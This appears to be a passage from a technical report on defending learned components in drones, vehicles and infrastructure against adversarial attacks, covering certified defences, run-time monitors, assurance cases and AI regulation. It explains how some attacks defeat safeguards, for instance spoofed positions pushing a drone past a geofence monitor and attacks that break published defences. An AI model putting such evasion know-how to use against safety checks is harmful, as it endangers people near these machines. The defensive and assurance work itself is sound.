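Encryption protects the stored model file, but the device has to decrypt the file to use it. A skilled opponent may find a key stored on board, and a drone that gets its key from the ground station at take-off can't load its model if it restarts in mid-air during jamming. Secure hardware keeps the key, and sometimes the whole calculation, in a protected part of the chip. That part often has little memory, so designers may have to shrink the model or accept slower decisions. Neither encryption nor secure hardware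 stops an opponent from training a copy of the model on the device's responses.

Deleting the model is another option, and Shrestha and colleagues mention that a drone's emergency procedures may include erasing sensitive data. However, a crash that cuts the power would prevent the deletion, and a false alarm would leave a working drone without its model in flight.

Operators can also give parts of a fleet different models. If there are k versions in equal numbers, an attack built on one of them succeeds against a random drone with probability

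$$s = \frac{w}{k} + t\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

where w is its success rate against the captured version and t is its success rate against the others. Suppose that w is 90% and t is 30%. With a single model the attack succeeds 90% of the time, and with five versions 42%. The gain depends on t, which will probably be high if all five come from the same base model and data. An opponent who captures several drones can also design one attack against several versions at once.

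The main drawback is extra testing, since five versions need five sets of safety tests. Each version may also fail in its own way, which makes the fleet less predictable for its operators. Replacing the model after a loss also requires more testing, and someone has to notice the loss first.

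## Technical safeguards and how they are tested

An operator who loses a drone must assume that someone can study its model at leisure. Keeping the model secret no longer helps, so the remaining safeguards have to work against a white-box attacker. Engineers can make the model harder to fool, compare its output with other evidence, or limit what the machine does when the output is wrong.

### Training on attacks

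Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has altered each example as harmfully as the rules allow:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d \in S} L(\theta,\, x+d,\, y)\Big]$$

Projected gradient descent approximately solves the inner maximization, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the altered examples. If the attack takes ten gradient steps per example, training needs roughly 11 times as much computation as it would without the attack. The finished model runs as fast as before, so the method is suitable for drones.

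Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. *FrameShield* (2025), a detector of unusual events in video, became less accurate on unaltered video after adversarial training. A different training objective recovered a little of that accuracy but noticeably weakened the detector's resistance to attack on every dataset. A likely reason for the trade-off is that some features predict the right answer well but are easy for an attacker to change, so the model has to learn not to use them.

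Adversarial training also prepares a model only for attacks that resemble those used in training. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that training against small pixel changes gave limited protection from three well-known physical attacks. They then trained models on images in which the attacker could fill a small rectangle with any pattern, and these models resisted all three attacks well. The kind of attack used in training therefore matters more than its strength. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report that even training on physical attacks often fails to carry over to new weather or unfamiliar objects.

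Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)*, cite evidence that adversarial training becomes much less effective when engineers compress a model by converting its numbers from 32-bit to 8-bit, a common step before putting it on a small chip. GuardAI is a three-year European project, running until September 2027, on defences for AI in drones, connected vehicles and 5G networks.

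### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies described for radio classifiers, works with any classifier f. With ε for the noise, the smoothed classifier g is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose f gives the most common answer with probability at least p_A and any other answer with probability at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the input shorter than R can alter g's answer, where

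$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse normal distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.32.

The proof considers the worst classifier that fits the known probabilities. With two possible answers, its boundary runs at right angles to the attacker's change. After a change of length ℓ, it still gives the original answer with probability

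$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\ell}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, this probability falls from 90% to 74% at a length of 0.16 and to 50% at 0.32, where the guarantee ends.

More noise allows a larger radius but hides detail that the classifier needs. The table gives results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Noise σ | Correct on clean images | Radius | Correct, with guarantee at this radius |
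|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These radii are small compared with the change a printed object can make to an image. A radius of 1 covers a change of about 8 brightness levels out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels. A sticker that fills 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image covers about the same number of pixels, but it can change each one by half the brightness range. Even in a single colour channel, that change has a length of about 16, which is 50 times the radius in the example and five times the largest in the table.

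The guarantee is also slow to compute, because p_A can only practically be estimated by running the network on many noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds on a desktop graphics card. A prediction without a guarantee took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier returned no answer for 12% of images. An attacker could increase that share by changing images by slightly less than R.

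### Guarantees against a patch

Certified patch defences are better suited to stickers. They guarantee that a single patch of limited size, whatever its pattern or position, can't change the network's answer. Most of them mask parts of the image. *PatchCleanser* (2021) uses enough masks that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. If the network's answers differ between masks, the defence adds a second mask to decide which answer to trust. When the network classifies a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the permitted size can change the result.

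PatchCleanser classified 83.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly and could guarantee the answer for 62.2%. It took 672 milliseconds per image, compared with 12 to 44 for defences that run the network once. A camera recording 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame. The paper suggests defending only some frames of a video, but a car at 60 km/h travels 11 m in 672 milliseconds and would rely on undefended frames over that distance.

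Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, put the usual cost of strong patch defences at 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model. A cheaper approach restricts each internal feature of the network to a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. If the patch is p pixels wide, each feature covers r pixels and neighbouring features are s pixels apart, the patch affects at most

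$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features in each direction. With p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, that is 6 by 6 features. The drawback is that features with such a narrow view recognise objects less well. One early defence of this type was right on only 54.6% of clean ImageNet images, while standard networks exceed 80%. PatchCURE combines the two approaches, and its fastest versions run about as fast as an undefended network, with weaker guarantees than PatchCleanser.

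*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks, placed so that each possible patch is hidden by exactly six of them. If the classifier's answers for the masked images disagree, CertMask returns the one that appears exactly six times, or the majority answer if none does. The paper reports guarantees for 75.5% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser on the same type of network.

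This rule seems to leave a gap because a patch may also stop working when a mask hides only part of it. The correct answer can then appear more than six times, and CertMask would return the majority answer, which could be the attacker's. The single round also takes a lot of computation. With the published settings for a 2% patch, the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, and the network must run once for each.

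All these guarantees depend on the patch's size in the image, which changes as a vehicle moves. A sticker that fills 2% of the image at 20 m fills 8% at 10 m, so a guarantee for 2% patches no longer holds once the car is closer than 20 m. The results above also apply to assigning one label to a whole image, whereas a drone steers by the position and size of the bounding box around an object.

### Comparing independent evidence

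A consistency check compares the model's output with other information available to the system. It helps only if the attacker can't control both. PercepGuard failed against the adapted FlyTrap umbrella because it checked only the bounding box, which the umbrella's pattern had altered.

| Comparison | What the attacker must control at once | A known way past it |
|---|---|---|
| Different sensors | Every sensor in the comparison, or one object that misleads them all | An object that both camera and lidar miss |
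| Successive time steps | Each step, with plausible changes in between | A false satellite position that drifts slowly |
| Physical laws | All the readings that the law connects | Coordinated changes to a grid's meters |

The choice between braking on one sensor's report and waiting for a second extends to any number of sensors. Suppose a vehicle brakes when at least k of its n sensors report an obstacle. An attacker then has to fool k sensors to fake an obstacle and n − k + 1 to hide one. With three sensors and k = 1, the attacker has to fool one sensor to fake an obstacle and all three to hide one. With k = 2, either attack requires fooling two. The two numbers add to n + 1, so changing k only shifts protection from one attack to the other. Adding a sensor increases the total, provided that no single object or signal can fool several sensors.

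Some checks depend on the data they are meant to verify. GuardAI corrects a vehicle's satellite-based position by matching its camera view with a satellite image, but it uses the reported position to choose which image to fetch. The correction worked best on small errors, removing more than 66% of an 8 m error, 50% of a 10 m error and only about 20% of a 15 m error. If the trend continues, it would correct little of a 100 m shift introduced by an attacker. The check would be more independent if it chose the image using a position that doesn't come from the satellite receiver, such as one based on the vehicle's measured movement.

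### A simple controller that can take over

Run-time assurance is meant to keep a machine safe when its learned component is wrong. In the classic arrangement, known as Simplex, a complex controller normally runs the machine. A second controller does much less, perhaps only braking or hovering, but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor hands control to this fallback under a switching rule, which must trigger early enough for the fallback to keep the machine out of danger.

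A drone's geofence, a boundary it must not cross, is a simple example. Suppose the drone flies straight at the fence at speed v, takes a time τ to react, brakes at a rate a and knows its position to within e. The monitor has to switch when the distance to the fence falls to

$$D = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e$$

At 15 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, braking at 5 m/s² and a position error of 3 m, D is 33 m. D is the same whether a backdoor, a misleading sign or an ordinary mistake made the learned controller fly towards the fence, so the engineers don't have to predict the attack.

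The monitor and fallback still depend on an accurate position. If an attacker shifts the reported position 50 m back from the fence, the monitor won't switch to the fallback until the drone is 17 m past the fence. Reacting and braking take another 30 m, so the drone stops 47 m outside the boundary while its own records show it inside. Verifying the fallback's code wouldn't reveal the problem, because the code is working correctly.

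A cautious monitor could compare two independent position estimates and use whichever is closer to the fence. An attacker could then stop the drone by shifting one estimate towards the fence. Hovering is a reasonable response for a few minutes, but a drone with little battery left needs a fallback that can also land it safely. The designers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back, or an attacker could keep switching the drone between that controller and the fallback.

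A collision monitor is harder to build than a geofence because it has to detect obstacles. It can do this without a neural network by braking for any lidar point in the vehicle's path. But if an attacker has removed those points, as in the Autoware test, the monitor will not brake. A monitor that used radar would have a better chance of detecting the obstacle.

Some designs are meant to keep a system running while it recovers from an attack. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe SpecGuard, which counters false sensor signals on drones. They report that it recovers in 92% of cases and needs 15% extra computation. Such a system suits a drone that can't stop safely, but engineers would find it harder to verify than a command to hover.

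### Why published defences failed later

Researchers have broken many defences soon after publication, including the ten detection methods and 13 defences mentioned at the start. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and broke six completely and one partly.

Seven of the nine had the same weakness. As a simplified example, suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to one of eight levels before the network receives the image. A very small change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack can't use it to find changes that would fool the network. The attack's failure makes the defence look strong, but the network may be as easy to fool as before.

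An attacker who knows about the rounding can apply it when running the network but ignore it when computing the gradient. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Neither method requires more access than the attacker had in the original test.

A sound test therefore has to look for reasons why the attack might have failed. Several requirements follow:

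- State the permitted changes S and the attacker's knowledge before testing.
- Design the attack for the whole system, including filters, monitors and the rule that combines their results.
- Check that the attack behaves sensibly. A larger permitted change should never lower its success rate, and full knowledge should help at least as much as black-box access. Liu and Shu's attack on the 30-bus grid failed this kind of check.
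- Report clean accuracy and false alarms for the same settings as the attack results.
- Test the compressed model on the device that will run it, and measure the longest delay as well as the average.
- Use real objects in a closed loop and record what the machine did. If an attack fails in all of 30 independent trials, its true success rate could still be almost 10%.
- Publish the code so that people who didn't build the defence can attack it.

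If its proof is correct, a certified defence avoids the cycle in which new attacks defeat each new defence, but testers still have to check that the software matches the proof and that real attacks stay within the set of input changes the proof covers.

### Results on small computers

Several results from 2026 were measured on hardware that could fit on a drone or a small robot. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed smoothing on small test images. Standard smoothing took 91.8 seconds per image on a Jetson Orin Nano, a compact AI computer, and 690.9 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4 with a smaller network. Their method, which replaces the noisy copies with an estimate of how noise would spread through the network, took 2.8 seconds on the Jetson and 1.4 seconds on the Raspberry Pi.

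This is a large improvement, but the method is still far too slow to check every camera frame. The result is also probably not a guarantee in the original sense, because the statistical bound covers errors from sampling the approximation but not errors in the approximation itself. In one test at σ = 0.5, standard smoothing applied to a network trained without noise classified 8.4% of images correctly, while the reported figure for the new method was 85.4%. The two figures should be close if the approximation accurately described how the network behaves under noise. *RRISE* (2026) also avoids sampling, by using a trained estimator that needs only one run per image, but a real guarantee would again need a bound on the estimator's own error.

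GuardAI's main result concerns purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate pictures. The aim is to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. Standard purification can take hundreds of steps. Savva and colleagues use fewer steps and a model more than 85% smaller, and report that their method runs up to 60 times faster, including on a Jetson Xavier NX. They don't give the time per image, so it is unclear whether the method could keep up with a camera.

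They also tested purification with an adaptive attack that approximates gradients and averages over randomness. Accuracy under attack rose from 55.7% with standard purification to 74.3% with the faster version. This test is better evidence than one with an old attack, but it is surprising that a much smaller model resists better. The approximate gradients may work less well against the faster version. Exact gradients should be easier to compute with fewer steps, and an attack that used them would be a more convincing test.

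GuardAI's test of combined colour and infrared cameras is weaker evidence about attacks because it used random noise rather than deliberate attacks. On aerial images of vehicles, noise reduced the detection score from 39.9 to 16.2 with the colour camera alone and from 53.3 to 20.9 with both cameras. Adding the infrared camera improved the score with and without noise, but noise reduced the score by about 60% in both setups. The project plans drone trials with physical patches, altered video and jammed communications, and will measure false alarms and the time from detecting an attack to countering it.

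## Assurance: standards, guidance and approval

Engineers who have tested a safeguard still have to convince someone else that the whole system is safe enough to use. That person, who might be an aviation regulator, a utility's safety manager or a general, usually had no part in building it. The standard way to set out the argument is an assurance case, which *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) defines as a structured, auditable collection of arguments, supported by evidence, that a system meets requirements such as safety and security.

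*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that under UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on objective data. The paper also argues that confidence in a safety case has to be updated while the system is in service, because conditions change.

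### A short case for a drone that follows people

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its drone, which follows people at 12 m, never comes closer than 6 m. By the distance formula for such drones, the tracker must then never report less than half the person's true height. A minimal case has three claims:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The drone stays at least 6 m from the person | Claims 2 and 3 together imply it | The evidence for claims 2 and 3 |
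| 2. The controller keeps the reported height constant | The control rule is a short formula | Code review, simulation, flight tests |
| 3. The tracker never reports less than half the true height | The test videos cover the people, clothing and weather the drone will meet | 100,000 video frames without such an error |

Claim 2 is ordinary engineering. The evidence for Claim 3 is weaker than it first looks, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. If the frames were independent, 100,000 frames without an error would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3 in 100,000. Recording more video could strengthen the evidence, but it wouldn't fix the main problem.

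The FlyTrap umbrella drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro to within 6 m in three of ten flights. If the manufacturer's drone responded the same way, claim 3 would be false and claim 1 would fail with it. The 100,000 frames would still be evidence about ordinary use, but the argument would fail because the videos showed no patterned umbrellas and an attacker can bring one.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt an assurance case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) is about describing and managing defeaters, and cites tools that use language models to look for them.

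The manufacturer could limit claim 1 to places where nobody is likely to attack the drone, which may satisfy a film crew but not a police department. The manufacturer could also retrain the tracker on pictures of umbrellas, but would then need a new test against an attacker who knows about the retraining. It would be better to stop the drone whenever its obstacle sensor detects anything closer than 6 m. Claim 1 would then depend on the sensor, and the assurance case would need evidence that an attacker can't make the sensor miss a person. False obstacles, such as those in the DoubleStar study, would stop the drone, but claim 1 would still be true.

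Putting a number on the risk doesn't avoid the problem. The rate of dangerous events per flight hour is roughly

$$h = \lambda + a\,s\,b$$

where λ is the rate of ordinary failures, a is the number of attempted attacks per hour, s is the chance that an attack fools the tracker and b is the chance that the other safeguards then fail. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is one in a million, someone attacks once every 10,000 hours, s is 0.6 and b is 0.1. Attacks then add six dangerous events per million hours. If a shop starts selling the umbrella and attacks rise to one every 100 hours, they add 600. The drone hasn't changed, but a case that was acceptable last month no longer is.

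### Why learned components are hard to certify

Makers of conventional aviation software write requirements, turn them into a design and then into code, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, they also have to show that their tests exercised every decision in the code.

That method gives little information about a neural network. Its code is mostly multiplication and addition, and processing a single image runs nearly all of it. One test can therefore come close to full code coverage without showing what the network will do with the next image. The network's behaviour depends on millions of parameters, and nobody can identify which ones implement "detect pedestrians in rain". The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), says in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from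 the data and learning process behind it. A regulator therefore has to examine how engineers chose and labelled the data, and a new batch of training data amounts to a design change.

At the highest levels of safety, testing can't replace the missing trace. Regulators expect a catastrophic system failure on a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence from flying alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Testing can't show that conventional software meets that standard either, so its makers rely on evidence about how they specified, wrote and checked it. That kind of evidence is the hardest to produce for a neural network.

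The *WG-114* page of EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This is slightly misleading for a trained network whose parameters no longer change, because it normally gives the same output for exactly the same input. The difficulty is its sensitivity to small, deliberate changes in the input.

### Critical infrastructure: advice to keep AI at a distance

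On 3 December 2025 the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The document is advice, and sets out four principles:

- understand the risks of AI and train staff to recognise them;
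- check whether AI suits the task better than an established method does;
- put someone in charge of governance and testing;
- build in human oversight and a safe way to fail.

CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because the models can invent facts. For other AI, the agencies recommend limiting how far it actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. They acknowledge that human oversight may not be enough, since a problem in a system that AI controls directly can escalate before operators notice it. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand.

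Operators should therefore be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and set thresholds for when to do so, for example when the AI's outputs become too inaccurate. Such thresholds work well for a model that gradually gets worse, but less well under attack, because many attacks are designed to keep the output looking normal. The threshold then has to depend on something the attacker doesn't control, such as a separate sensor, which the agencies also suggest.

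The agencies prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI system, and the AI system has no permanent connection back. An intruder who takes over the AI then has no direct route to the pumps and breakers. The AI can only advise, and a person has to carry out the advice. This design doesn't protect the advice itself, because false readings can leave the plant along with genuine ones.

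The agencies also advise utilities to ask suppliers, as part of their contracts, where a model is hosted, what software it contains and whether the operator can switch off its AI features. This gives the buyer some leverage over hidden changes, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor that the supplier doesn't know about.

The document is weaker on how much evidence is enough. It recommends red-team tests and attention to adversarial inputs and poisoning, but doesn't specify what results a system needs to pass. Its worked example is a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets that include a 25% cut in downtime. The only risk named in the example is that a wrong prediction could lead someone to replace equipment too early. It doesn't mention the more dangerous error, in which the system misses a failure, or the possibility that an attacker might try to cause that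 error.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also say that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that current international AI standards mostly concern ordinary business computing. They refer operators to documents such as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

In October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) added a guidance sheet on zero trust, mainly for military and defence-industry networks. MeriTalk gives its title as *Hardening Department of War Critical Operational Technology Environments with Zero Trust Principles*. Zero trust means assuming that an intruder may already be inside the network and continuously checking every user, device and message. According to ExecutiveGov, NSA warns that adding AI to operational technology (OT) creates new ways to attack OT systems.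 The announcement set no deadline, and NSA accepts that old equipment may not support the necessary checks.

Zero trust would help against some attacks on learned components. For example, it could stop a malicious application from overwriting the spectrograms that a jamming detector reads. But it establishes who sent a reading, not whether the reading is true, so it would not stop an attack that places a misleading sign in front of a genuine camera.

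### Aviation: detailed proposals and no finished standard

EASA sorts AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI acts under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human involvement in real time. A drone that follows someone would probably count as Level 2 while its user is watching and as Level 3 if nobody is.

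EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone else fully and independently verifies its output. The agency also says applicants must show that any human "in the loop" has a realistic role, with suitable training, alerts and the ability to override the system. The December 2025 infrastructure guidance relies more heavily on human oversight but contains less about how to test whether that oversight works.

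EASA has not yet issued a complete set of binding rules specific to AI. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September 2026 list of recent work included only the first proposal. EASA (2026) also released a third version of its concept paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and accepted comments on it until 12 August.

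The industry standard is also late. SAE, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019, which began with a gap analysis, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to establish why existing standards can't be relied on to certify AI. The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, went out for comment in August 2025, when SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

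A report on information security for aviation AI is also a draft with the same target date. An analysis of how reinforcement learning fits the standard is due in June 2027. A manufacturer seeking approval for a learned flight policy may therefore have to negotiate its own evidence requirements with the regulator for some time.

The EU's more general security rules, known as Part-IS, already require aviation organisations to manage information-security risks that could affect safety. EASA says they apply from 16 October 2025 or 22 February 2026, depending on the type of organisation. The rules should make a manufacturer protect its training data and model files, but they are poorly suited to an attack that uses an umbrella against a drone without entering anyone's computer systems.

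Consumer drones face much lighter requirements than airliners. EU product rules for the smallest classes require a drone in follow-me mode to stay within 50 m of its pilot, who must be able to regain control. This distance limit does not address the umbrella attack, which brings the drone too close.

### Road vehicles: separate rules for safety and security

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the main international specification for AI safety in road vehicles. A PAS is a specification that ISO publishes before a full standard is ready. ISO/PAS 8800 extends two older standards to learned components. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronics and software, such as a failed chip, and ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian at dusk. ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for an assurance argument that covers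 the training data as well as the finished model.

Vehicle cybersecurity has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434, and regulation, UN Regulation No. 155. To get approval to sell a new model under the regulation, a manufacturer has to show that it manages cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no equivalent approval before sale.

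The regulation lists threats that manufacturers must consider. Most concern servers, communications, software updates and stored data, but the list also includes false satellite signals. Manufacturers must also assess any other relevant risk, which could include a deceptive patch on the road. But such a patch could easily go unassessed, because the safety team may regard it as a deliberate attack and leave it to the security team, which may also leave it out because it involves no intrusion into the vehicle. Approval under the regulation doesn't show how a car would respond to such a patch.

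### Military systems: a demand for realistic opponents

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tests must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. In effect, this requires testing with adaptive attacks, which is more than most civilian rules require.

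The directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone that homes in on a target chosen by its operator, are exempt from that review but must still meet the testing requirements. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, including reconnaissance drones and supply trucks.

It is easier to require tests against realistic opponents than to find people who can play that role. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, created the SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to build a specialist red team. The team is meant to try poisoning, physical patches and model theft on ground and air systems that are close to being fielded. This should produce much better evidence than an attack on a research model, because it tests the actual system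 with its operators and other sensors. Outsiders may never see the results, because publishing a weakness would help an opponent.

A flaw found just before a system enters service is also expensive to fix. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes assurance as a process that runs from development through fielding and use. It warns that defence organisations accustomed to testing conventional, deterministic software may be unprepared for AI, and says that the department must field AI faster than it has fielded systems in the past. The paper treats speed and rigour as compatible, but they will conflict whenever a red team finds a serious weakness a month before a deadline.

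### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, for example through backup systems. To be secure, a system must resist outsiders who try to change how it behaves. Providers must take suitable measures against poisoned data, tampered pretrained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. This list covers most of the attacks that researchers study, but the law doesn't specify how much resistance is enough.

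CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, is supposed to fill in the details. The draft dates from May 2026, and the standard is listed for publication in January 2027. It has clauses on testing for poisoning, testing with adversarial inputs and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. If the EU formally recognises the finished standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the law.

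CEN-CENELEC states in the draft that the measures don't guarantee protection against all attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use a different one and justify the choice in its documentation. Some flexibility is necessary because, for example, certified patch defences don't yet exist for many kinds of model. But this flexibility also means that two companies could both comply even if one tested its system much less rigorously than the other.

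Much of what this law appears to cover lies partly or wholly outside it:

| System | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| AI used as a safety component in running an electricity or water supply | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Intrusion detector used only for cybersecurity | Not as a safety component of infrastructure |
| AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
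| Cars, civil aircraft and civil drones | Only through later rules for each sector |
| Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | No |

These dates come from the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026 and replaced the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally subject to them only if their design later changes significantly, so a utility could install a system in 2027 and run it for years without meeting Article 15.

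For cars and aircraft, the Act mainly obliges the EU to take the Act's requirements into account when it next writes rules for those sectors. EASA is therefore drafting its own specifications. It describes NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act and says the proposal could later extend to other areas of aviation.

The Act's military exclusion depends on how a system is used rather than on who makes it. Selling a drone to an army doesn't exempt it from civilian rules if it is also sold to a fire service. But the Act doesn't require a tactical radio built only for armed forces to resist adversarial signals. Any such requirement has to come from national defence rules or the purchase contract.

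### Can existing safety engineering absorb learned components?

Many safety engineers think existing assurance methods, with additions, can cover AI components. They have long built acceptable systems from parts they couldn't fully trust, including human operators and commercial software whose code they had never seen. They would treat a neural network as another such part, specifying what it must do, measuring how well it does it and designing the rest of the system to tolerate its errors.

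AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, gives engineers a process to follow during development and argument patterns to fill with evidence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes the method, applies such patterns to an object detector for automated valet parking, and updates the confidence in its safety case from evidence gathered during operation. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* lists other worked examples, including a learned system for emergency braking in front of pedestrians.

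The examples show that engineers can write a well-organised assurance case for a neural network, but not that its evidence would still be valid under attack. A pattern may include a box for robustness, but someone has to supply the test result, and the FlyTrap example shows that a result can look sound even when the test used the wrong inputs.

Sceptics argue that no available result is strong enough for high-integrity functions, which must almost never fail. A comparison with IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety functions, supports them. For functions that act only on demand, its lowest level allows at most one failure in ten demands, and its third level at most one in 1,000. CertMask, one of the better certified defences against patches, reports a guarantee for 75.5% of test photographs. The 24.5% without a guarantee exceeds the lowest level's limit of one in ten.

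The comparison is rough. An image without a guarantee isn't necessarily one that an attacker can exploit, and telling pedestrians from empty road is easier than choosing among 1,000 categories. But an engineer who wants to claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 needs evidence for it, and attack tests are a slow way to get it. If an attack fails n times in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success rate p is about

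$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A limit of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 independent failed attacks. Even then, the result applies only to that method of attack.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) took a position between the two camps. It judged that learned sensors had improved greatly but were often still not good enough by themselves, and recommended monitors and diverse designs to reduce reliance on them. Most people on both sides would accept that today. They disagree about whether the monitor can be relied on for safety, which depends on the function.

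A mechanical relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure can protect a boiler from any mistake made by the neural network that controls it. The valve has no camera, network connection or training data, and engineers have well over a century of experience with such valves. Existing safety engineering can readily support a safety case that relies on the valve and treats the network as untrusted.

Recognising a pedestrian is different, because the monitor also has to perceive the road and can be fooled too. If the monitor fails too often under attack, the case needs another layer or a lower speed. At 10 km/h a shuttle bus can stop in about a metre after it starts braking, so its operator may be able to argue that even late detection is safe enough, but that argument doesn't work for a car on a motorway.
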